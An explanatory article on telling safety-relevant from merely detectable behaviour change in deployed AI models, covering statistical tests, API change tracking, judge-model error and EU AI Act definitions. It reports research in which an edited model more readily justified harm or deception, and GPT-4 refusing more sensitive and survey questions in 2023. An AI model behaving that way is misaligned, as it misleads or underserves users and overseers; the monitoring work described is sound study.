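# Telling safety-relevant change from merely detectable change in deployed AI systems

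## What counts as a change in behaviour, and what makes it a safety matter?

An AI system's behaviour can shift over the months or years it is in use, even if no one announces a new version. Monitoring means measuring a deployed system to find such shifts. Ordinary statistics can help settle whether behaviour changed, but deciding whether the change matters requires a judgement about harm, which needs other information.

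Suppose a company answers customers' health questions with a language model that it rents from a vendor. The model has had the same name since January. In March the company picks 1,000 test questions at random from a fixed pool, and the model refuses to answer 40 of them. In April it picks another 1,000 from the same pool, and the model refuses 52. Nobody at the company can tell whether the model has changed or, if it has, whether anyone should worry.

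A behavioural change, in the broad sense, is any difference in the distribution of a system's outputs or actions between two periods, versions or configurations. Almost every update produces one. A change is safety-relevant only if it raises the probability or severity of a stated harm by more than a stated amount. The company has a hint that behaviour has changed, but no information about whether the change is safety-relevant.

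### Where change comes from

The product sold under a model's name has several parts that can change independently. The vendor may train the model further and swap in new weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Someone may rewrite the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each user's message. Someone may also add a filter, a separate program that blocks or replaces replies. A filter's refusal can look just like the model's own to a customer, so the April rise could have happened without any change to the weights.

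Serving infrastructure can also change a model's behaviour. Different chips, or different ways of grouping requests on the same chip, lead to slightly different rounding, which can change the choice of a word and with it the rest of a reply. A software bug on the servers can have a far larger effect. Settings matter too, such as reasoning length, which is how much working text the model writes before it answers. A vendor that shortens it to save money may worsen answers to hard questions without affecting answers to easy ones.

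Other changes start outside the system. Teenagers may start using a chatbot built for office workers. People also learn how to phrase their requests, which a workshop participant called "interpretive drift", as quoted by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Facts can change too. If a regulator lowers the recommended dose of a drug, a model that gives the same answer as last year is now wrong.

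The word "drift" covers changes after deployment in a system's inputs, in its behaviour, and in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Anyone who reports drift needs to say which of these has changed, because the evidence for each is different.

### Behaviour as a distribution

A language model produces text one word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers from an unchanged model, and Rao and colleagues note that the difference can be slight or vast. A single odd reply is weak evidence that the model's behaviour has changed. A model's behaviour consists of all its possible replies to each question people ask, and the probability of each reply.

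A line of algebra keeps the parts separate:

average harm = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ q(y | x) h(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of requests of kind x, q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives reply y to such a request, and h(x, y) is the harm the reply does. New weights, prompts, filters, servers and settings affect q, a new group of users affects p, and the new dosing guideline affects h.

The company's test uses a fixed pool of questions, which holds p steady, so a true difference between March and April must come from q. This makes it a sensible way to find out whether the vendor changed something. Even with a larger sample, though, the test cannot detect changes that come from new users, or the problem of the outdated dose, where the replies are the same as before and only their consequences differ.

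### The vocabulary of a comparison

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the investigator tries to reject. Here the null hypothesis is that the model's true refusal rate was the same in both months. The observed rates were 4.0% and 5.2%. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is the effect size, which is the magnitude of the change in units that people can interpret.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. For these samples it is about 0.20, so an unchanged model would produce a gap this big about one time in five. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the company has no grounds to declare a change. But the result is also far from showing that nothing changed. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions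 of the study. Here it runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 3.0 points, and a rise of 3.0 points would mean three quarters more refusals than in March.

Now suppose the company had asked 10,000 questions each month and counted 400 and 520 refusals. The effect size is still 1.2 points. The p-value drops to about 0.00005, and the interval narrows to between 0.6 and 1.8 points. The company knows its refusal rate more precisely, but the model is no more dangerous than it was under the smaller test.

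A false alarm occurs when the company declares a change although the system is the same. With a cut-off of 0.05, this happens in about one in twenty comparisons of an unchanged system. A miss occurs when the system has changed and the company fails to notice. Power is the probability of avoiding a miss for a true change of a given size. If the true refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 5.2%, a test with 1,000 questions a month would have a power of only about 25%. To reach the customary 80%, the company would need about 4,800 questions a month. With 1,000, the smallest true change it would detect with 80% probability, called the minimum detectable change, is about 2.8 points, which the company should have calculated before March.

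### When a change is a safety matter

Detection and safety relevance vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Safety-relevant | Not safety-relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected** | A refund agent begins to skip an identity check in 5% of cases, up from 0.5%, and a weekly audit finds the rise | A chatbot's replies grow 2% longer, and a test on a million replies finds the difference with near certainty |
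| **Undetected** | Dangerous dosing advice goes from 1 reply in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, while the operator checks 1,000 replies a month | New servers alter a few word choices and leave the meaning alone, and no test picks this up |

In the dosing example, there is still about a 61% chance that the month's sample contains no dangerous reply, even though the risk has risen fivefold. An operator who finds none has the same clean result as the operator with the new servers. With the longer replies, the alarm is statistically correct because the change is real, but it will feel false to the engineer who has to investigate it. Quoting a "false alarm rate" is therefore likely to cause confusion unless the writer says whether it counts alarms raised when nothing changed or alarms raised when there was no harm.

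A larger sample alone can also move a case from the bottom row to the top, but to move it from the right-hand column to the left, somebody has to name a harm, who it affects, and how bad it is.

If the twelve extra refusals concern requests for a lethal combination of sedatives, the change may protect people. If they concern the signs of poisoning in a small child, the harm is delayed treatment, and at worst death, for children whose parents turned to a chatbot first. The refusal rate is 5.2% in both cases, and it doesn't show what the questions were or who asked them. A participant quoted by Rao and colleagues said that knowing whether the users are children, doctors, office staff or elderly people in care changes the stakes.

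Severity is hard to judge when a harm is small for each person but affects very many people. Rao and colleagues cite Paeth and co-authors, who ask how incident reports could capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and can't be observed in any one of them. Slightly worse health advice for a million customers might be one example. Monitoring for individual victims would find none, and comparing averages might detect the change without showing how much harm it does.

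Once the harm, the people it affects and its severity are defined, someone still has to decide how large an increase is acceptable. They should set this limit, called the tolerance, before anyone looks at the data.

### Two definitions in European law

The EU's AI Act contains two definitions that address this problem from opposite directions, both quoted in *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions. The Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which is close to safety relevance as described above, but doesn't specify an amount.

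A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following: a person's death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition is based on outcomes, so a system can cause a serious incident even if its behaviour has never changed.

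The EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system, after it reaches the market or enters service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed, but it need not have caused harm.

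Suppose the health chatbot fell under the high-risk rules and its refusals rose because the provider had added an unplanned filter. The filter would be a substantial modification if it affected compliance, even if no customer came to harm. If a refusal contributed to a death, that would be a serious incident. Some safety-relevant changes fit neither definition. An update that the provider planned in its initial assessment is not a substantial modification, whatever it later does to the risk. When only the users or the medical guidelines have changed, it is hard to call that "a change to an AI system". A higher probability of harm is not an incident until the harm occurs. Neither definition includes a number that could serve as a statistical tolerance.

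Both definitions remain as first enacted, although the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. That regulation rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added two definitions about company size. The chapter that contains the Act's definitions has applied since 2 February 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems, which give "substantial modification" its practical effect, will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems tied to the product laws in Annex I.

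The start date for reporting serious incidents is less clear. *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's legislation tracker, lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates. The European Union's amending text probably explains the difference. It postpones the sections that classify systems as high-risk, but the reporting duty is in Article 73, outside those sections. The duty would then already apply formally, although the rules that decide which systems it covers would not have taken effect yet.

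The amended Act also applies a test of change to high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk requirements begin to apply. These systems will generally come under the Act only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The provision doesn't say how to measure significance, which could make a large financial difference for older products. The Commission must also give providers guidance on planning their monitoring, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

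### What practitioners told NIST

The law leaves measurement to the people who run the systems, and many of them say they lack the means to do it. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Rao and colleagues count 33 participants at the workshop for federal agencies, 26 at the one for outside experts and 157 at the one for the NIST AI Consortium. (These figures add up to 216, although the report elsewhere gives the number as more than 250.) The staff also reviewed 87 papers released through June 2025.

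Two of the workshops were by invitation, the organisers made no recordings, and the published quotations come from notes. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The result is a good catalogue of what worries people in the field, but it can't show how many organisations have a given problem, and it leaves out any method published after mid-2025.

One participant asked whether anyone had established baselines, and others wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The health company has a baseline, its 4.0% from March, but an operator that started counting in April would have 52 refusals and nothing to compare them with. The health company still has no threshold, and Rao and colleagues record the need for thresholds without proposing any values. They also list as an open question how marginal an AI feature in a commercial product must be before it needs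 no monitoring, which is also a question about tolerance.

Trustworthy records of the right answer, known as ground truth, are scarce. Rao and colleagues cite Dolin and co-authors, who describe such labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". This scarcity is probably the most serious of the gaps for safety. An operator can estimate q in the formula above by sampling replies, but to estimate h it has to learn which replies were wrong and what happened to the people who relied on them. Participants mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. For example, a program can count refusals overnight, but delayed treatment shows up in hospital records that the company will never see.

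Incident reports might fill part of the gap, but participants complained that monitoring based on them depends heavily on news coverage. A rise in recorded incidents may reflect more harm or just more coverage. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed also found that each incident database uses its own criteria.

A company also has to decide what to do with a result. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked who could act on a finding. The health company rents its model, so it can't restore the March weights. It can complain to the vendor, rewrite its own system prompt, send some questions to a nurse, or switch the chatbot off. Switching it off over twelve refusals would be reasonable if the questions were about poisoned children but not if they were trivial, and the company's test did not record which kind they were.

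## How do tests tell a real change from sampling noise?

The health company's count of refusals can stay level while everything else in the replies changes. For instance, a model might stop sending people with chest pain to hospital without refusing any more questions. To catch changes that nobody thought to count, the company can compare the replies themselves with a two-sample test. The company takes a batch of replies from each month and works out how often two batches from an unchanged model would differ by at least as much as these do.

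### Shuffling the labels

The company first fixes the prompts and the sampling settings, since changing either would alter the replies. It sends each prompt to the model several times in March, stores the replies, and does the same in April. It calculates a distance between the two batches, a single number that grows as the replies become less alike. Even an unchanged model's replies are worded differently each time, so the company needs to know how large the distance gets by chance.

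To find out, it mixes the March and April replies to each prompt, deals them at random into two new groups of the original sizes, and calculates the distance again. It repeats this 999 times. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "March" and "April" carry no information, and the true labelling is just one more random deal. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

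If 19 of the 999 shuffles match or exceed the real distance, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Statisticians call this a permutation test. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, apply it with a distance based on how similar the replies are in meaning. They report the distance as an effect size alongside the p-value. They also point out that a high p-value means only that their similarity score showed no shift, and the replies may still differ in ways the score doesn't measure.

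Shuffling needs a minimum amount of data. There are only 20 ways to split six replies to one prompt into two groups of three, and swapping the two groups leaves the distance between them unchanged. At least two of the 20 splits therefore match the observed distance, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1, even if the March and April replies have nothing in common. With four replies from each month, the minimum is about 0.03.

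### Maximum mean discrepancy

The distance can take many forms. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, chose one called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2 E[k(y, v)]

Here y and y′ are two replies from the old version P, and v and v′ are two replies from the new version Q, all to the same prompt. The function k, called the kernel, scores how similar two replies are, and E stands for the average over all such pairs and all prompts. So the formula adds the average similarity within the old version to the average similarity within the new one, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the versions. If the versions are the same, a pair taken across them is no different from a pair taken within one, and the terms cancel to zero. (Many textbooks call this quantity the squared MMD.)

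Suppose the March model answers a question with "see a doctor" 90% of the time and "wait" 10% of the time, and the April model gives those replies 70% and 30% of the time. Let the kernel be 1 when two replies match and 0 when they don't. Two March replies match with probability 0.82, two April replies match with probability 0.58, and a March reply matches an April reply with probability 0.66. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

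Real replies are long and almost never match word for word, so this kernel would need an enormous sample. Gao and colleagues got better results from a kernel that counts the positions at which two replies have the same word fragment. With this kernel, the measured difference between two versions can in principle be zero even when they differ, but the test needs far fewer replies to find the differences that commonly occur. The choice of kernel determines which differences a test can detect. For example, a kernel that recorded only whether each answer was correct would detect only changes in accuracy.

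To measure the test's power, Gao and colleagues altered five open models in known ways. They stored the weights at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-made. The prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the models had to continue. With an average of ten replies per prompt and a cut-off of 0.05, the test had a median power of 77.4%, although its power was much lower for the mildest loss of precision. It could also detect a little extra training on computer code, even though none of the prompts involved code.

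### From one audit to continuous tracking

Companies usually sell access to a model through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive replies without access to the weights. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 such services, run by nine companies and offering four of Meta's Llama models, against the weights that Meta had published, and 11 failed the test. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every service from Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that the company did not learn the results before publication.

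*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. At one service, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave replies that differed statistically from those of the official models on a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts the auditors sent.

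An audit that costs a dollar becomes expensive when run hourly on hundreds of services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that costs less because it requests very little text. The method sends the single letter "x" and requests one word fragment, along with the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely fragments. Those probabilities hold much more information than the fragment itself, but they vary between requests. The method therefore averages the logarithm of each fragment's probability over several requests, takes the mean absolute difference between two periods, and runs a permutation test.

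*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that doesn't need probabilities. Only 23% of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned them. The team sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable fragment. For most prompts, the first fragment is then the same every time, even after a small change in the weights. But for some prompts, which the team calls border inputs, two fragments are almost tied, and the slightest change can tip the model permanently towards one of them. The team finds border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each as a reference, and later compares a few new answers with them.

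The simplest rule, which declares a change whenever a fragment appears in one sample and not in the other, can raise false alarms when samples are small. If an unchanged model is equally likely to produce either of two fragments, three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, and each time the rule would wrongly report a change. With ten new answers, the rate drops to about 0.2%. The researchers used only three answers, but they used five prompts and averaged the distances.

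Both teams tested their methods on models they had altered by known amounts, sometimes by a single step of training. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model gets a higher score than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What each check requests | AUC | Cost per year of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
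| *2025 comparison* | | | |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, replies of 50 fragments | 0.67 | $146 |
| Algebra quiz | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Token probabilities | The letter "x", one fragment with probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| *2026 comparison* | | | |
| Model equality testing at temperature zero | Settings tuned for accuracy | 0.88 | $67 |
| Border inputs | Five prompts, three one-fragment replies each | 0.90 | $2.20 |

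The two comparisons used different models and alterations, so their accuracy figures can't be compared directly. But the savings in both are large enough to make it practical for an outsider to monitor a whole market.

The 2025 team checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Because nobody outside the providers knew when a change had occurred, the team set a strict threshold of 12 standard deviations above a service's recent average and also required the change to meet a minimum size. The 2026 team watched 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The other changes in both studies have little or no confirmation, so neither team could calculate a false-alarm rate for live services.

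### When many replies carry little information

The p-values so far apply only to the prompts in the test. The company usually wants to know about all the questions its customers might ask, and then the choice of test prompts adds further uncertainty.

Suppose it has 30 questions and writes six paraphrases of each, which gives 180 replies a month. Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar treatment, so the sixth tells the company less than a new question would. The correlation between replies to the same question measures how much less. If the correlation is 0.4, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for 180 unrelated questions by a factor known as the design effect:

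design effect = 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.4 = 3

The 180 replies provide as much information as 60 independent replies. Adding paraphrases would hardly help, because at this correlation 30 questions can never provide more information than 75 independent replies, however many paraphrases are used. If the company draws a fresh set of 30 questions each month and ignores the correlation, its standard error will be too small by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of 3. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would then do so about 26% of the time.

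The problem is just as large in widely used benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent, giving a design effect of about 9. The ratio was 1.88 for a mathematics test that repeats each question in ten languages and only 1.10 for another reading test, so an analyst has to calculate the correction for each set of questions. Miller's formula does this by adding up the products of deviations within each group of related questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, and its design also includes a null test on two samples of the same model.

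### Asking the same questions twice

The company can remove much of the noise by putting the same questions to both versions and analysing the difference question by question. A question about a lethal overdose is likely to draw a refusal in March and again in April, so its difficulty cancels out. For two versions A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is large when the versions find the same questions hard. Paraphrases still need care, but what matters now is how strongly the *differences* are correlated within a question.

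*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives varying answers to the same question, and averaging several answers reduces it. Data noise comes from which questions happened to be sampled, and averaging more answers to those questions cannot remove it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that solve about half the problems would have to differ by 11 percentage points before an ordinary comparison found the difference significant. Either averaging or pairing, which compares the models question by question, lowers this threshold to 8 points. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

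The distinction also determines which noise the company should account for. If it only wants to know whether the vendor changed something, the 30 questions are just a probe, and only prediction noise matters. If it wants to claim that refusals rose across everything customers ask, it must also include data noise, or it will be overconfident in that claim.

How many repeated answers are worth collecting depends on how much scores vary between questions compared with between answers to the same question. In Miller's example, answers are scored right or wrong and question difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half, but no number of answers cuts it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because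 this changes the behaviour under study. Border inputs rely on a temperature of zero, but they are used to detect that a model differs, not to estimate how it behaves for customers.

Wang used only tests whose questions have correct answers and did not correct for correlated questions, so the gains may differ for refusals or safety ratings. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that handles pairing, clustering and multiple tests. It starts from the observation that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

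### Judges and servers

Few companies can afford to have people read every reply, so many use a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's replies but adds errors of its own. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 replies from a safety benchmark under several wordings of the instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, disagreements between judges about particular replies for 16.7%, and the wording of the instructions on its own for less than 0.5%.

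The usual error bars leave out the uncertainty that the judge introduces. In Messing's safety and political examples, they were 53% to 70% too small, so the true uncertainty was two to three times as large as reported. Collecting more replies makes this worse, because the interval narrows around a single judge's opinion. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

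A judge's errors distort a comparison over time less if the judge stays the same. A judge that is slightly too strict in both months adds roughly the same error to each score, so much of the error cancels when the scores are compared. But the judge is often a vendor's model too, and if the vendor updates it in April, the health company's safety score can change even though its chatbot hasn't. The company can check for this by having the April judge rescore the stored March replies.

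Server load can cause similar confusion, because the rounding differences described earlier vary with how many requests a server handles at once. Results can therefore depend on the time of day. Messing cites an experiment by Yuan and co-authors in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points purely because of infrastructure. If the company samples on a quiet night in March and a busy afternoon in April, the permutation test may well detect a difference, since it assumes that only chance separates the two batches. Sampling at many hours in both months helps to distinguish these fluctuations from a permanent move to new chips, which is a real change in behaviour.

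### Many tests at once

To learn which topics changed, the company may divide its questions into 20 topics and test each with a cut-off of 0.05. If the tests are independent, an unchanged model will produce at least one "significant" change 64% of the time. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues used it to combine their results from three sets of prompts. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm low, but it misses many real changes.

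The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all declared findings. The investigator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests and multiplied by the chosen rate. She then declares a finding for every p-value up to and including the last one that falls below its limit.

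Say that ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.045, and five more above 0.2. For a rate of 5%, the limits run 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and so on. The three smallest p-values pass. With no correction there would have been five findings, and with Bonferroni only one. (Repeating a test week after week also multiplies false alarms, and calls for methods designed for continuous monitoring.)

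### In what respect has the model changed?

Even a flawless two-sample test shows only that the model differs. Gao and colleagues checked whether a larger MMD went with a larger difference in accuracy on programming problems, and found only a moderate relation (R² = 0.39). In one comparison the MMD was high but the accuracies were almost equal, because both versions failed nearly every problem, one by writing incorrect code and the other by writing gibberish.

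Tracking probabilities gives even fewer clues. Chauvin and colleagues say their 2025 method can't distinguish a new model from new servers or describe what changed. One of their 37 detections was probably a superficial change in how the service turns numbers into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. When the team asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the health company might learn no more from its own vendor.

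*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tries to describe in words how two versions of a model differ. The method sorts prompts into groups by topic and collects replies from both versions. For each group, one language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and describes how the versions differ. A second model then reads the description and a single reply to a held-back prompt, without being told which version wrote the reply. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of one version over the other. The description passes if the scores for the two versions differ by more than chance would explain. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, set at 5%, accounts for the number of descriptions tested.

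A test needs to hold back some of the prompts, because a language model can always generate a description of how two sets of replies differ, even if they differ only by chance. A description that fits only the replies it was based on will fail on replies to the held-back prompts.

The researchers began with differences they had created themselves. They gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personalities, then looked for that personality using prompts about other traits. Every run produced at least one description that matched the hidden personality, and on average 65% of the prompt groups did. They then examined three real modifications, using one set of prompts about personality and values, one of sentence openings about people and groups, and one of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over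 three runs.

| Modification | Personality and values (of 135) | Sentence openings (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model is the most interesting case for safety. Its makers meant to change ten facts, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model's responses then digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. The model also endorsed dominance more often and more readily justified harm or deception. A standard personality test that records only "yes" or "no" showed almost no shift.

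The model trained on another model's reasoning stayed on topic better and rejected harmful ideas more consistently, so its large change was partly an improvement. The model without knowledge of Harry Potter left more sentences unfinished and made more factual errors about people, though the effect was mild.

At about $0.09 per description, all three sets of prompts would cost around $18, so this is a reasonable follow-up when a cheaper test raises an alarm. However, many descriptions combine several differences in one sentence, and Pope and colleagues warn that a description can pass without every part of it being true. One that mentioned both Albania and a willingness to deceive might pass because of the Albania part alone, so anyone worried about deception would have to test for it separately.

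The method also depends on typical replies, and its creators acknowledge that it may miss rare failures. It may never sample a bad reply, just as the monthly check of 1,000 replies could miss dangerous dosing advice. Even if one were among the 20 replies that the describing model reads for a group, it would probably not look like a pattern.

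## Why can a significant change be harmless and a dangerous one go undetected?

A significance test divides the difference between two versions by the noise in that difference. The noise shrinks as the investigator collects more replies, so with enough of them a trivial change will be statistically significant, and with too few a dangerous change will go undetected.

### Dividing by the standard error

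When the investigator compares two rates, the test statistic is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / SE, where SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the observed rates in the old and new versions, and n is the number of replies from each. SE is the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one pair of samples to the next. With the usual significance cut-off of 0.05, the investigator declares a change when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Because SE shrinks with the square root of n, collecting 100 times as many replies makes z ten times as large if the observed rates don't change.

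Suppose an update raises a chatbot's refusals from 2.0% to 2.1%, and all the extra refusals concern limericks about celebrities.

| Replies per version | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 0.0000006 |

In all three rows, the effect on users is one more refused limerick in every 1,000 requests. With a million replies per version, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.14 percentage points, so the change is almost certainly real and almost certainly small. (A small rate can still matter when a service handles many millions of requests, but that depends on what it refuses.)

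### How many replies does a rare harm need?

Now suppose that another update raises the rate of severe failures, such as lethal dosing advice, from 1 in 10,000 replies to 3 in 10,000. The operator tests the new version on 2,000 prompts. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − 0.0003)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%. Seeing exactly one failure is only about twice as likely with the new version as with the old one, so it would be only weak evidence that the rate has risen. One failure may still be reason enough to act, even without statistical evidence of an increase, because such a reply could kill someone.

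If the operator tests both versions on 2,000 prompts each and the old version never fails, the new version must fail at least six times for the difference to be significant. With the true rates above, fewer than one in 20,000 such tests would give a significant result.

The number of replies needed from each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the cut-off and 0.84 from the demand for 80% power. For a rise from 1 to 3 in 10,000, this gives about 78,000 replies per version, in which the operator should expect about 8 failures from the old version and 23 from the new one.

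By the same formula, the limerick change needs about 315,000 replies per version, so it is harder to detect. But a program can count refusals in ordinary traffic with very little effort, while someone with medical knowledge has to recognise a lethal dose. The measurements that are easiest to make therefore get the large samples, whether or not they concern the worst harms.

A judge model could read the 78,000 replies, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, it would add about 78 false flags to each version's count. The operator would then compare roughly 86 flags with 101, and statistical power would fall from 80% to about 20%. A person could remove the false flags by checking every flag, which is manageable with fewer than 200. This check would not recover failures that the judge missed.

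The operator can also concentrate the test on dangerous requests. If all the severe failures occur in the 1% of requests that mention overdoses, the failure rate among those requests rises from 1% to 3%, and about 770 replies per version are enough to detect the change, a hundredth of the number needed when testing on all requests. But the operator has to know in advance where the failures will occur. A test made up only of overdose questions would miss a new failure in advice about chest pain.

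### The rule of three

An operator who finds no failures can still calculate how bad the true rate might be. If that rate is p, the probability of n clean replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

upper limit = 3 / n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster themselves. They give it as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for samples of more than 30. (Some statisticians use a stricter version, in which the probability is 2.5% and the limit is about 3.7/n.)

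If 2,000 replies contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 15 in 10,000. The operator therefore can't rule out a rate five times that of the dangerous update, let alone show that nothing has changed. To lower the limit to 3 in 10,000, the operator needs 10,000 replies without a failure. A system that still had the old rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce such a run only 37% of the time, so most operators of the safer version would fail to show that it is safer.

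The rule also assumes that the replies are independent and that the operator recognises every failure. If the 2,000 prompts are 200 questions, each paraphrased ten ways, and the paraphrases of a question always fail together, the effective sample size is 200 and the limit rises to 1.5%. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles.

### The American Statistical Association's statement

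In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) published six principles on the use of p-values, its first position on a specific matter of statistical practice (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). About twenty experts met for two days in October 2015 to agree on the main points, and several months of drafting followed. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar stress that none of the content was new, and that statisticians had been giving the same warnings for decades "to little avail".

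The fifth principle is that a p-value measures neither the size of an effect nor the importance of a result. The explanation covers both directions: "Any effect, no matter how tiny, can produce a small p-value" if the sample is large or the measurements are precise, and a large effect may produce an unimpressive one if the sample is small. The third principle warns against basing a scientific, business or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. According to the sixth, a fairly large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well. (Showing that a change is smaller than the tolerance takes a different procedure, an equivalence test.)

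The association left power, error types and alternative hypotheses out of the statement to keep it simple. Wasserstein and Lazar record that not everyone in the group agreed. Someone planning a test for rare harms will therefore find a warning in the statement but no help choosing a sample size.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known argument about change in a deployed language model was over what a large and undoubted difference means. It involved the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, that OpenAI dated March and June 2023. Those models are now old, but the same mistakes are still easy to make.

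In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same prompts to both versions of each model at temperature 0.1 to reduce randomness. The final version of their study covers eight tasks.

| Task and measure | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers (1,000), correct | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
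| Counting "happy" numbers (500 questions), correct | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100), answered directly | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions), answered | 97.6% to 22.1% | up about 2 points |
| Easy programming problems (50), reply runs unedited and passes the tests | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Questions that require several searches of Wikipedia, exact match | 1.2% to 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
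| US medical licensing exam, correct | 86.6% to 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
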